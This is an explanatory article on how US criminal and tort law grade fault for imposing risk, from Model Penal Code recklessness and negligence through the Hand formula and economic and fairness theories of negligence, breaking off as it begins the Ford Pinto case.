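# Recklessness and negligence: how the law grades blame for imposing risk

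## How the law grades people who put others at risk

Recklessness and negligence are legal grades of fault that apply mainly to people who endanger others without setting out to hurt anyone, such as a driver who speeds past a school or a landlord who ignores a gas leak. They are the middle grades of a longer scale. Purpose and knowledge rank above them and cover people who want to cause harm or are practically certain that they will. Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault, ranks at the bottom. In criminal law, the scale helps courts decide whether someone has committed a crime and how serious it is. Courts also use it in tort law, the branch of civil law under which injured people sue for money. The scale measures culpability, which is how much blame a person deserves for an act, rather than how much harm the act did. If two motorists each kill a pedestrian,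 the more culpable one may go to prison for years while the other owes only compensation.

The best-known version of the scale comes from the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code for US states that the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, adopted in 1962. State legislatures were free to enact, adapt or ignore it. By 1983 thirty-four states had passed new criminal codes influenced by it, according to the foreword to the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The legal scholar England (2022) notes in *Stated Culpability Requirements* that the culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the code. Some states copied them almost word for word, as the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* shows.

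### The grades in the Model Penal Code

Older criminal law used many terms for a guilty mind, such as "malice aforethought". The Model Penal Code reduced these to four: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Under section 2.02, a person is guilty of a crime only if they acted in one of these ways toward each material element of the offence, meaning roughly each fact that makes the conduct harmful or wrongful. If the definition of a crime does not specify a state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies the requirement for a lower one, so a person charged with reckless killing cannot avoid conviction by showing that they killed on purpose.

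A person acts purposely toward a result when their conscious object is to cause it, even if the result is unlikely. Someone who mails a badly made bomb, thinking it will probably fizzle but hoping it kills, has the purpose of killing.

A person knowingly causes a result, such as a death, if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A man who blows up a cargo plane for the insurance knows that the pilot will die, even if he is sorry about it. A strong suspicion would not be enough. The test is looser for existing facts, such as the presence of drugs in a suitcase. A person knows such a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false.

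Someone who repeats a risky act so often that harm is almost certain does not obviously cause that harm knowingly. The criminal law scholar Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, imagines a person who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime and can therefore predict at least one faultless accident that destroys someone else's property. He argues that this driver should not be guilty of knowingly destroying property. Similarly, he argues that an employer the size of Wal-Mart should not be guilty of knowingly employing undocumented workers just because it can be statistically certain that it has thousands of them, however hard it screens.

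Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and disregarding it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Prosecutors must therefore prove four things, and the defendant wins if they fail to prove any one of them.

The defendant must have been aware of the risk. It is not enough that the danger was obvious, or that anyone else would have noticed it. A motorist who has felt the brake pedal sink to the floor, thought "these could fail", and driven off anyway meets this requirement; one who never gave the brakes a thought does not. (English courts took a wider view for about two decades, until 2003, and counted some people reckless who had given no thought to an obvious risk.)

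The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no numerical threshold, so jurors have to decide case by case. Some theorists doubt that this is a separate requirement. In *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan argue that we cannot decide whether a risk is substantial without considering whether it is justifiable. The dispute matters most for small chances of enormous harm.

A risk is unjustifiable when the reasons for running it are not good enough. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient, knowing that one in five such patients dies on the table, consciously runs a large risk of death but is not reckless, though it would be reckless to run the same risk to try out a new scalpel. Under the Code, jurors must consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the defendant, so they weigh the reasons for running the risk against the danger as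 the defendant understood it.

The last requirement is gross deviation, which means jurors must find that the defendant fell far below the conduct of a law-abiding person. The Code does not criminalize every risk that people shouldn't take, such as driving a little tired or leaving a ladder out. The definition gives jurors little help in deciding how far below the standard is far enough.

Criminal negligence is defined in nearly the same way as recklessness. The risk must again be substantial and unjustifiable, and the defendant must again have departed grossly from a standard, in this case the care that a reasonable person would have taken. But a reckless person knowingly takes the risk, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Because the departure must be gross, criminal negligence is a good deal worse than the everyday carelessness that supports a civil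 claim, and lawyers often call it gross negligence to keep the two apart.

The Code makes little use of strict liability. Section 2.05 allows it for minor regulatory offences, called violations, which are punishable by a fine at most. The drafters explained in the explanatory notes that a violation is not a crime and carries none of the condemnation of a conviction, so legislatures need not require proof of fault.

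### How the grades sort killings

The effect of the grades is clearest in homicide, because the harm is the same every time. Pennsylvania divided murder into degrees in 1794, and most American states followed. The Code dropped the degrees and sorted killings by grade of fault instead. The right-hand column gives the longest ordinary prison term for each offence.

| Grade of fault toward the death | Offence | Longest ordinary term |
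|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness | Manslaughter | 10 years |
| Criminal negligence | Negligent homicide | 5 years |
| No fault | No offence | None |

Two rules can lower the grade of a deliberate killing. A killing that would otherwise be murder is manslaughter if the killer acted under extreme mental or emotional disturbance for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse. The grade of the crime also follows the lowest grade of fault that the killer showed toward any element, including the facts that would have justified the killing. So someone who deliberately kills an apparent attacker, negligently believing that this is the only way to stay alive, counts as a negligent killer.

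The second row of the table is unusual because it puts some reckless killers on the same level as deliberate ones. The Code does not define extreme indifference further, so readers have to infer its meaning from cases. Simons gives the example of a torturer who means to keep the victim alive to prolong the pleasure, but misjudges and causes the victim's death. The torturer neither wants the death nor is practically certain of it, yet few people would call this mere manslaughter. His other examples are firing into an occupied house or car and playing Russian roulette with another person.

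Real prosecutions look much the same. In Justia's *Neitzel v. State*, a 1982 Alaska case, a man shot a woman dead with a rifle, possibly while trying to see how close he could come without hitting her, and was convicted of second-degree murder. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for AI, describes a California case in which Marjorie Knoller's two huge dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. There had already been some thirty incidents in which the dogs had bitten, lunged at or otherwise threatened people and other dogs. The trial judge thought murder required Knoller to have known of a high probability of death, while an appeal court thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state's supreme court settled on a test between the two, which required her to have been aware that she was endangering another person's life.

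In none of these cases was the killer's conduct anywhere near certain to cause death. The cases seem to rank above ordinary recklessness because so little justified the risk. A teaching chart from UMKC School of Law presents the inquiry as weighing the utility of the conduct against the magnitude of the risk.

Prosecutors can fail to win a conviction even when the danger was well documented. Indiana charged the Ford Motor Company with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto. Prosecutors argued, according to Just Security, that executives knew about the design flaw and consciously disregarded the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

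States that borrowed from the Code have changed the boundaries between its grades of fault. New York stays close to the Code. The statutes in Open Casebook's *Homicide* make reckless killing a class C felony and criminally negligent killing a class E felony, two classes lower. Pennsylvania treats both as involuntary manslaughter, which is normally a misdemeanour. A killer's grade of fault therefore matters a great deal within any one state, but the punishment for each grade varies from state to state.

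The line between knowledge and recklessness usually separates murder from manslaughter, but ordinary people have trouble finding it. Simons reports an experiment by Francis Shen and colleagues, who asked lay subjects to sort concrete scenarios into the Code's categories and choose a punishment for each. The subjects could reliably tell purposeful conduct from knowing, reckless from negligent, and negligent from blameless, but not knowing from reckless. Simons suspects they did not see why a mere increase in the believed level of risk should be decisive. If he is right, the Code's four terms are a less natural ranking of blame than the table suggests, at least between knowing and reckless.

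### Risk without injury

Most risky acts hurt nobody, and criminal law mostly does not punish them. Section 211.2 of the Code is the main exception. A person commits the misdemeanour of recklessly endangering another by recklessly engaging in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. The drafters generalised the offence from older statutes on particular dangers, such as reckless driving and the reckless use of firearms. They also added a presumption that pointing a firearm at someone is both reckless and dangerous, whether or not the person holding it believed it was loaded.

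The longest ordinary sentence for reckless endangerment is one year, compared with ten if the same reckless act kills someone. The same part of the Code has no offence of negligent endangerment, so a person who fails to notice a deadly risk has committed no crime against anyone if nobody is hurt.

People who want the harm don't get the same reduction in grade when they fail to cause it. They are guilty of an attempt, which under section 5.01 of the Code requires the purpose of causing the result or the belief that one's conduct will cause it. Attempted murder is a second-degree felony with a maximum sentence of ten years, the same grade as a reckless killing.

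### The counterparts in tort law

Civil courts consider similar states of mind, but to decide who pays for an injury and how much. American judges usually start from a Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules in some field of law. Restatements are not binding, but the Institute for Legal Reform (2011), a business advocacy group, says judges treat them as "gospel". The current one for physical injuries is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whose first volume came out in 2010.

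Its top grade, intent, combines the Code's two highest grades. A person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result, according to section 1 as given in the textbook from CALI, a publisher of teaching materials for law schools.

Recklessness comes next and is slightly wider than in the Code. Section 2 covers a person who knows of the risk, or who knows facts that would make it obvious to anyone else in that position. In either case, the precaution must have been so small a burden, relative to the danger, that omitting it demonstrates indifference. The older second Restatement has a similar knowledge requirement. Its section 500, which appears in the notes to California's standard jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, requires only "reason to know" the facts that would alert a reasonable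 person. A motorist who has felt the pedal sink but never concluded that the brakes might fail could thus be reckless in a civil court and only negligent in a criminal one.

Courts apply these definitions loosely. Recklessness in tort goes back to early eighteenth-century English cases about the care of other people's goods, and Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, finds that judges have never settled what it means. Some equate it with gross negligence, while others treat it as more serious. Courts in Massachusetts and Alaska use almost the same test as in criminal cases. The Ohio Supreme Court, as quoted in a later decision in the Caselaw Access Project, defined it as "conscious disregard of or indifference to a known or obvious risk", which can cover people who never thought about the danger. Criminal courts tend to resolve borderline cases in the defendant's favour, but Rapp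 notes that tort law has no such rule.

Negligence in tort is a failure to take reasonable care under all the circumstances. The failure need not be gross, so a moment's inattention at a junction can be enough. Section 3, as Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* sets it out, lists three main factors: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions were. Judges can combine these in the Hand formula, which requires a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. According to Perry (2024), the predominant view is that the formula is meant to encourage efficient conduct.

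Strict liability matters more in tort than in criminal law. Under section 20 of the Restatement, anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the physical harm that results, however careful they were. An activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Driving does not qualify, even though it kills far more people, because nearly everybody drives.

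The grade of blame makes little difference to the victim's compensation, which depends on the injury. Damages for a broken leg are the same whether the defendant was blasting carefully or driving badly. The biggest change is between negligence and recklessness, because recklessness, like intent, can lead to punitive damages, which are awards beyond compensation. Rapp notes that these are rare in other cases of accidental injury.

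Recklessness also removes several defences. A footballer cannot normally sue over an opponent's carelessness, since players accept that risk, but can sue over reckless disregard for their safety. A finding of recklessness can defeat a government body's immunity, and it overrides the defence that the victim was also careless. Rapp would even define recklessness by this function, as what lets a plaintiff recover where the ordinary rules of negligence would prevent it.

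### Four people and one risk

Suppose that four people each expose one stranger to a 1-in-100 chance of death.

A shooter wants a stranger dead and fires from so far away that the shot has only a 1-in-100 chance of killing him. A driver whose mechanic has told her that her brakes are failing drives anyway to save the price of a taxi, with a 1-in-100 chance of killing a pedestrian. A second driver makes the same trip with equally bad brakes, but he doesn't know they are failing because he hasn't had them checked for years. An ambulance driver runs a red light with a patient whose heart has stopped, and the minutes saved raise the patient's chance of survival by far more than 1 in 100.

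In each case, the expected harm to the stranger is one hundredth of a death, so if a hundred people did what any one of the four did, about one stranger would die. American law would probably treat the four as follows, with the longest ordinary prison terms under the Code.

| | If the stranger dies | If the stranger is unhurt | Civil claim over a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter (purpose) | Murder, life | Attempted murder, 10 years | Compensation, perhaps punitive damages |
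| Driver who knows the brakes are bad (recklessness) | Manslaughter, 10 years | Reckless endangering, 1 year | Compensation, perhaps punitive damages |
| Driver who never checked (negligence) | Negligent homicide, 5 years | No crime against the person | Compensation |
| Ambulance driver (no fault) | No crime | No crime | Nothing |

Some of these entries depend on a jury. Jurors would have to find that a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone is substantial, which they could plausibly do when the only benefit was a cheaper trip. If they thought the driver's attitude was callous enough, they could also find extreme indifference, which would make the killing murder. The driver who never checked might not be convicted of anything if jurors saw years without an inspection as ordinary sloppiness rather than a gross deviation, though he would still owe compensation.

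None of the four "knows", in the legal sense, that the stranger will die, because a 1-in-100 chance is far from practical certainty. The first driver knows that her brakes are bad, but that is knowledge of an existing fact, and she is only reckless toward the death. The shooter has no more reason than she does to expect a death, but he is a murderer if the shot kills because he is trying to kill.

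The four cases pose a problem for outcome-based appraisal, which judges a risky act only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The ambulance driver poses the least difficulty, because the patient's survival is also an outcome and can count in favour of the trip. But the shooter and the two motorists put the stranger in the same danger with no such benefit, and if the stranger dies, the maximum sentence is life for the shooter, ten years for the first motorist and five years for the second.

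## The view that fault is a matter of expected cost

Some economists of law think costs explain the differences between these sentences. They treat the Hand formula as a general test of fault, and the higher grades of blame as rough signs that someone fell far below its standard or that others like them will be hard to deter. Their account doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Its best-known proponents are Richard Posner, a federal judge who also taught at the University of Chicago Law School, and William Landes, an economist there.

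### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

The theory's central formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines while clearing the way to another barge. Soon afterwards all six barges broke loose and drifted downriver until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and later made up a story to explain his absence.

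The two men had been careless with the lines. The harder question was whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, had been careless too and should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of cases about absent bargees and found no general rule. He proposed that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for not taking them if B is less than P × L.

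Hand put no figures on any of the three. He reasoned that tugs were constantly shifting barges in a busy wartime harbour, in a hurry and in short January daylight, so somebody was likely to do the work badly. Against this, he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had an excuse. The company recovered all of its loss from the collision, which the bargee could not have prevented, but only two thirds from the sinking.

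Numbers make the formula easier to follow. Suppose a chemical company could spend $1 million on a safety system that would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 million explosion. The expected harm is $500,000, half the price of the system, so the company is not negligent if it goes without, even if the plant later blows up. If the explosion would cost $5 billion, the expected harm is $5 million and the company must buy the system, though the explosion is no likelier than before. The threat of liability gives the company a reason to do so without any order from a regulator, since $1 million is less than an expected $5 million in damages, at least if the company could pay such a judgment. (Jurors often dislike companies that reason this way.)

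On the expected-cost view, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $5 million, although many people would much prefer the certain loss. Economists usually answer that anyone who dislikes such gambles can buy insurance, but this answer works better for injuries such as broken legs than for disasters no insurer would cover.

### How much care is enough

Hand's case was about one precaution that the owner either took or didn't, but more often the question is how much care to take. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an online guide, therefore graphs the formula, with the amount of care along the bottom and its cost up the side. Each extra unit of care tends to cost more than the one before and usually prevents less harm. The economic standard is to keep adding care until the next unit would cost more than the harm it prevents.

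Imagine a tank of chemicals whose rupture would cost the neighbours $10 million. Each yearly inspection costs $50,000.

| Inspections a year | Chance of rupture | Expected harm | Harm prevented by the last inspection | Inspections plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $500,000 | n/a | $500,000 |
| 1 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
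| 3 | 0.7% | $70,000 | $30,000 | $220,000 |

The company should inspect twice. A third inspection would cost $50,000 and prevent only $30,000 of expected harm. Someone who compared three inspections with none would miss this, because the three together cost $150,000 and prevent $430,000 of expected harm. A company that inspects only once cannot defend itself by pointing out that it has already removed most of the risk, because a second inspection would prevent more expected harm than it costs.

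A company that inspects twice still has a 1% chance each year of wrecking the neighbourhood, and if it does, the neighbours cannot recover anything for negligence. Economists accept this because preventing the remaining accidents would cost more than the accidents themselves. But they tend to favour strict liability where the best way to reduce harm is to do less of an activity rather than to do it more carefully. A company that must pay for every rupture has a reason to store fewer chemicals or to store them where fewer people live.

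Courts ask what a precaution would have cost a reasonable person, not the particular defendant, so an unusually clumsy driver can be negligent even if driving safely is very hard for him. Economists also explain this standard by cost, since measuring each person's abilities would be expensive.

Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, argue that tort law is best understood as a system for getting people to spend efficiently on safety. This is a claim about what courts actually do, and legal scholars still disagree about it. Hylton (2024) defends it, arguing that economic theory has explained the grounds of the common law of torts. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* argues instead that judges seldom mention a test of this kind, rarely apply it, and almost never reach results that it explains. Carroll Towing gives the economists little support, since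 Hand calculated nothing and thought that harbour custom might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Judges might still do well to reason this way, even if they do not do so now.

Other critics approve of comparing the burden of a precaution with the risk it would reduce, but object to adding up burdens and risks across people. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* discusses a lawsuit over cigarette lighters that were not childproof. The plaintiff, Calles, argued that childproofing would cost each buyer a few cents, while its absence exposed a buyer with children to an expected loss many times larger. She was comparing one person's burden with another person's risk, which Posner's version of the formula does not require.

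### States of mind as evidence of cost

Criminal law is harder to explain in economic terms, because so much depends on what the defendant was thinking. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, remarks that one can read many books on economics without finding the word "intent". He suggests that states of mind matter as evidence about the burden of avoiding a harm, its probability and the value of the conduct.

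He explains recklessness as a very large gap between B and P × L. He argues that there is a case for criminal punishment when B is low relative to P × L and L is itself large. Both conditions matter because prison is expensive for the state and miserable for the prisoner, and because heavy penalties also deter lawful conduct that is close to what the law forbids. If the penalty for carelessly injuring someone in a car accident were death, people would drive too slowly or give up driving. Courts will often convict the wrong people when B and P × L are close, and ordinary damages are enough when L is small. This gives an economic reason for the Model Penal Code's requirement of a gross deviation.

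On this account, awareness matters because a person who already knows about a danger can usually avoid it at little cost. The four people who each put a stranger at a 1-in-100 risk of death illustrate this. Suppose a death counts as a $10 million loss, so the expected harm to each stranger is $100,000. Suppose also that 1 in 20 cars left unchecked for years has brakes as bad as the second driver's.

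| | What they could have done instead | Burden | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter | Stayed at home | Less than nothing | $100,000 |
| Driver who knows the brakes are bad | Taken a taxi | $40 | $100,000 |
| Driver who never checked | Had the brakes checked | $100 | $5,000 |
| Ambulance driver | Waited at the light, cutting the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points | $1 million | $100,000 |

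The first driver could have removed the whole danger for the price of a taxi. The second would have had to pay a mechanic just to find out whether there was a danger, and the mechanic would probably have found nothing. The precaution the first driver turned down was fifty times better value, so an economist can rank her conduct as worse without considering her character.

Posner treats wilful blindness similarly, defined as deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects. A buyer who suspects that goods are stolen and deliberately doesn't ask is criminally liable. In effect, the rule imposes a duty to investigate when doing so would take almost no effort.

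Intent is a sign that an act had a high probability of causing harm and little social value. Posner compares two people who each leave a restaurant with somebody else's umbrella. One took it by mistake, and such mistakes are rare and take some effort to avoid. The other came to steal an umbrella and would have saved effort by staying at home, so the burden of avoiding the theft was negative. The theft was also likely to succeed, because people are more likely to cause a harm when they are trying to, a point Posner takes from *An Economic Theory of Intentional Torts* (Posner and Landes 1981). The theft produced nothing of value, since the thief could have bought an umbrella.

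Posner sees most serious crimes as ways of taking something without bargaining for it. A killer who has chosen a victim could offer money first, though the victim would refuse any amount, whereas a motorist cannot negotiate with every pedestrian she might hit.

This view also helps with people who know that they will cause harm but do not want to. The managers of a railway can predict that their trains will kill some people at crossings this year. Posner denies that this makes them murderers, because they gain nothing from the deaths themselves, only the money saved by not preventing them, which may be worth more than the harm. The same reasoning would clear Simons's lifelong driver, who can predict at least one accident, but not the man who blows up a cargo plane for the insurance, because insurance fraud produces nothing of value. The economists' account arguably handles these cases better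 than the Code, whose definition of knowledge leaves out the value of the activity.

For Posner, the cost of a risk depends on more than the number of expected deaths. Most people would accept a modest payment to run a tiny risk of death, but would not accept any payment for certain death. He concludes that many small risks spread over a crowd can be a much smaller loss than one large risk to a single person, even if someone in the crowd is almost sure to die.

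He concedes that his account of intent is not entirely satisfactory. Jurors usually have to infer a defendant's state of mind from the defendant's acts, so they could in principle skip that step and ask whether the acts were wasteful. He suggests that "intent" may just be the layman's word for taking something without bargaining for it.

### Punitive damages and the chance of escape

Compensation alone gives people too little reason to be careful if they often get away with the harm they do. Suppose a factory can dispose of its waste properly for $3,000 or dump it in a river at night, doing $10,000 of damage. If the victims can trace only one dumping in ten, the factory expects to pay an average of $1,000 in compensation per dumping, so dumping is cheaper than proper disposal.

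The remedy is to set the total award at D = L/p, where L is the harm and p is the chance that the injurer will be held liable. Here D is $10,000 divided by 0.1, or $100,000, of which $10,000 is compensation and $90,000 is punitive damages. The factory now expects to pay $10,000 per dumping, equal to the harm, and will dispose of the waste properly. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

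Posner finds the same pattern in old criminal penalties. Americans in the nineteenth-century West hanged horse thieves because they caught so few, and medieval courts boiled poisoners in oil partly because poisoners were hard to detect. He also uses the multiplier to explain why prisons exist. A murderer with $1 million and a 50% chance of conviction expects to lose at most $500,000, however large the fine, so the state needs some other way to deter murder.

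American courts award punitive damages mainly according to the defendant's fault, not according to the multiplier. Under the multiplier, a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian in front of a dozen witnesses should pay little or nothing extra, because he is almost certain to be held liable and his multiplier is therefore close to one, while a merely careless factory whose fumes are hard to trace should pay many times the harm. Landes and Posner, in *New Light on Punitive Damages*, examined 46 cases, most from January 1986, in which appeal courts had upheld punitive awards. Thirty-three involved intentional wrongs such as fraud and battery, and all but two of the 13 accident cases involved plain recklessness or gross negligence. In the volumes of reports they searched, appeal courts upheld punitive awards in 23% of the cases about intentional wrongs and 2% of those about accidents.

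Landes and Posner think the two approaches overlap, because people who do harm deliberately may also try to hide it. That applies to fraud but not to the drunk driver. Polinsky and Shavell mention a second reason for punitive damages, which is to take away the illicit gains from malicious acts. This would cover someone who enjoys hurting others, but the driver with bad brakes gained only a taxi fare. Calandrillo (2012) accepts that the economic theory and the law conflict, and thinks the law should change to fit the theory. On this view, courts should award punitive damages against defendants who have escaped liability before, even by luck and without egregious conduct, and should not impose enormous awards just because the conduct was offensive.

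### The incompetent assassin

Intent does not always indicate a high probability of harm, because some people who intend to kill are unlikely to succeed. The shooter has only a 1-in-100 chance of hitting anyone. The gap between burden and expected harm is about $100,000 both for him and for the driver who knows her brakes are bad. If the grade of fault depended on that gap, they should receive similar sentences, but the Code punishes him far more severely. A worse shot, with a 1-in-10,000 chance, would create an expected harm of only $1,000 and would still be guilty of attempted murder.

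Awareness can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the second driver never looked at the brake warning light on his dashboard. Looking would have taken no effort, so he could have avoided the risk as easily as the first driver, but under the Code he is still at most negligent.

Economists reply that courts should consider what punishment would achieve, as well as the cost of the single act. Posner discusses a man whom a guard seizes as he enters a bank to rob it. The man has harmed nobody, but he is likely to try again, and prison will stop him for a while. Similarly, a man who shoots at someone from half a mile away and misses can shoot from closer next time. Punishing failed attempts also makes a crime less attractive without raising the penalty for success, which matters most when the attempt is likely to fail. Someone with a 1-in-100 chance of killing can almost ignore the penalty for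 murder, because he will probably fail, but 99 times out of 100 he risks the penalty for an attempt.

The reply also relies on the act having no value. Driving is useful, and long sentences for bad driving would also deter some good driving. Nobody loses anything if long sentences make people overcautious about firing at strangers. Posner thinks the ideal amount of such crime is close to zero, so the law should try to eliminate it, whereas with driving the aim is only to make people consider the harm they might do. This is a good economic reason to give the shooter a longer sentence than the driver. But the extra years depend on what the shooter and others might do in future, rather than on the danger to this stranger.

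Posner accepts that, on this view, the state should not punish some people who try to kill. He considers two would-be killers who fail by mistake: one shoots a pillow, thinking it is a man asleep in bed, and the other repeatedly stabs a voodoo doll of his enemy. The first is dangerous, because next time the man may be in the bed. The second will never kill anyone this way, so imprisoning him would be costly and prevent nothing. On economic grounds, the state should leave him alone, just as it should leave the ambulance driver alone. The driver was trying to save a patient and the man with the doll was trying to kill someone, but that difference matters to the economist only if it changes what punishment would prevent.

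## The view that fault is unfairness to the people put at risk

Other theorists think economists misdescribe negligence. In their view, careless people do wrong mainly by treating someone else unfairly, because they keep a benefit for themselves and leave the other person with the danger. Whether they also waste society's resources is secondary. These theorists write mostly about tort law, where a particular victim sues a particular injurer. If negligence suits existed to reduce waste, it would be odd for the damages to go to the victim rather than to whoever could prevent the most accidents with the money.

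Under the Hand formula, the chemical company does nothing wrong by not installing the $1 million safety system, because the expected harm from an explosion is only $500,000. Suppose the explosion would kill the fifty people who live beside the fence, and count each death again as a $10 million loss. The company exposes each of these neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying without asking them, and they get none of the savings.

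### What the company owes its neighbours

The law professor George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should pay for injuries from non-reciprocal risks, meaning risks greater than, and different in kind from, those their victims impose on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither can recover merely because the other was flying. A pilot who crashes into a house owes the owner compensation, because people in houses do not endanger pilots. Fletcher would excuse some defendants, such as those who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger, but he would not excuse anyone on the ground that their activity was worthwhile overall.

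The neighbours drive past the plant and burn gas in their kitchens, but nothing they do gives the company's staff a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. So on Fletcher's view, the company must pay if the tank explodes. The company might still choose not to prevent the explosion, since $500,000 in expected damages is cheaper than a $1 million safety system. His rule may therefore change who bears the loss without changing how many people die. The rule also gives an odd result when two equally reckless motorists crash into each other. Their risks are reciprocal, yet courts would call both negligent.

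Gregory Keating, another law professor, objects to the way economists weigh costs. In *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996), he borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. Rational people pursue their own aims efficiently, while reasonable people are also willing to live by terms that others could accept as fair. A man who stores chemicals in the desert and endangers only himself can sensibly compare the price of a safety system with his own expected loss, because he both keeps the savings and bears the danger. When the company's directors make the same comparison, the company keeps the savings but the neighbours bear the danger.

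Keating thinks fair terms would give bodily safety more weight than money, since people need to be alive and reasonably healthy to pursue almost any aim. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he defends a test that appears in some American safety statutes. The test requires people whose activity creates a significant risk of death or grave injury to reduce that risk as far as they can without making the activity unviable. The company would have to buy the system unless the price would put plants like this one out of business.

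In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, Richard Wright starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat other people merely as means to our ends. He argues that the standard of care depends on who runs the risk and who gains from it. People who endanger only themselves may weigh costs against benefits, but those who endanger others for their own profit may not impose a significant risk that the others have not accepted, however large the profit. Wright is more lenient about activities that everyone needs, provided that the operators have made them as safe as is feasible and the remaining risk is not too serious. This would probably clear the ambulance driver who runs a red light, since the stranger at the crossing may need an ambulance one day, but it would not clear the company, which could have made its plant safer.

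Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher and law professor, sees the wrong as a violation of equal freedom. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), he argues that nobody is in charge of anyone else, so each of us may use our own body and property only in ways that leave others equally free to use theirs. We all have to accept some danger from other people's ordinary activities, or nobody could do anything. But the Hand formula would entitle the neighbours to the safety system if it cost $400,000 and not if it cost $1 million. Ripstein rejects making the level of safety they can expect depend on the company's expenses, because that lets one person's purposes determine another person's security.

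English judges have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords found for the cricket club because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. But Lord Reid said he would not have counted the difficulty of taking precautions in the club's favour. He thought a club should not play on a ground at all if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk to people outside.

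### How much care fairness requires

Economists reply that none of this tells the company when to stop. Once it has installed the system, it could spend another $1 million on a thicker tank, and then another on a wall around the tank, and remove less risk each time. If fairness forbids every risk, nobody may drive. If it forbids only significant risks, someone has to decide which risks are significant, and it is hard to see how they could do so without asking what it would cost to avoid them. (The same difficulty faces the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and then has to allow exceptions.)

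Fletcher and Ripstein can answer part of this without mentioning costs, because they compare the plant's risk with the risks neighbours routinely impose on each other. The plant's risk is clearly much greater. But the level of routine risk partly reflects costs. People accept some danger from cars because life without cars would be expensive and inconvenient, and nobody could work out a fair speed limit from the idea of equal freedom alone.

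Keating considers the cost of precautions only to ask whether the activity could survive it. This test could require a profitable industry to spend $100 million to prevent one expected death, while allowing a struggling industry to leave a worse danger in place. If the plant makes a cheap antibiotic, patients may also end up paying for some of its precautions.

A more promising answer is to compare burdens and risks one person at a time, much as Calles did in the lawsuit over cigarette lighters. Suppose the company would pass the $1 million on to its 100,000 customers, at $10 each. Each neighbour faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, an expected loss of $10,000. No customer could reasonably ask a neighbour to run that risk to save the customer $10, so the company must buy the system. This method uses the same figures as the Hand formula, but it doesn't let 100,000 small savings add up to outweigh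 one person's danger.

It gives worse answers when many people share the danger. Imagine that an explosion would release a cloud of gas and kill fifty of a city's 5 million residents, with the wind determining which fifty. Each person's chance of death is now 1 in 100 million, an expected loss of ten cents. The company could prevent this for $400,000, or $4 a customer. The Hand formula would require it to do so, since the expected harm is still $500,000. If we compare one person at a time, though, each customer's $4 outweighs each resident's ten cents, and the company may leave the tank as it is.

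The economists are therefore right that fairness theorists need to consider costs. But considering costs does not require the Hand formula, because a person can consider them without adding them up across people. Refusing to add them up looks most attractive when a few people bear a serious risk so that many others can each save a little, and much less attractive when the total risk is large but each person's share of it is small.

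### What Ford knew about the Pinto

Ford is the most famous company to be accused of trading lives for money. On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour. The Pinto burst into flames. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

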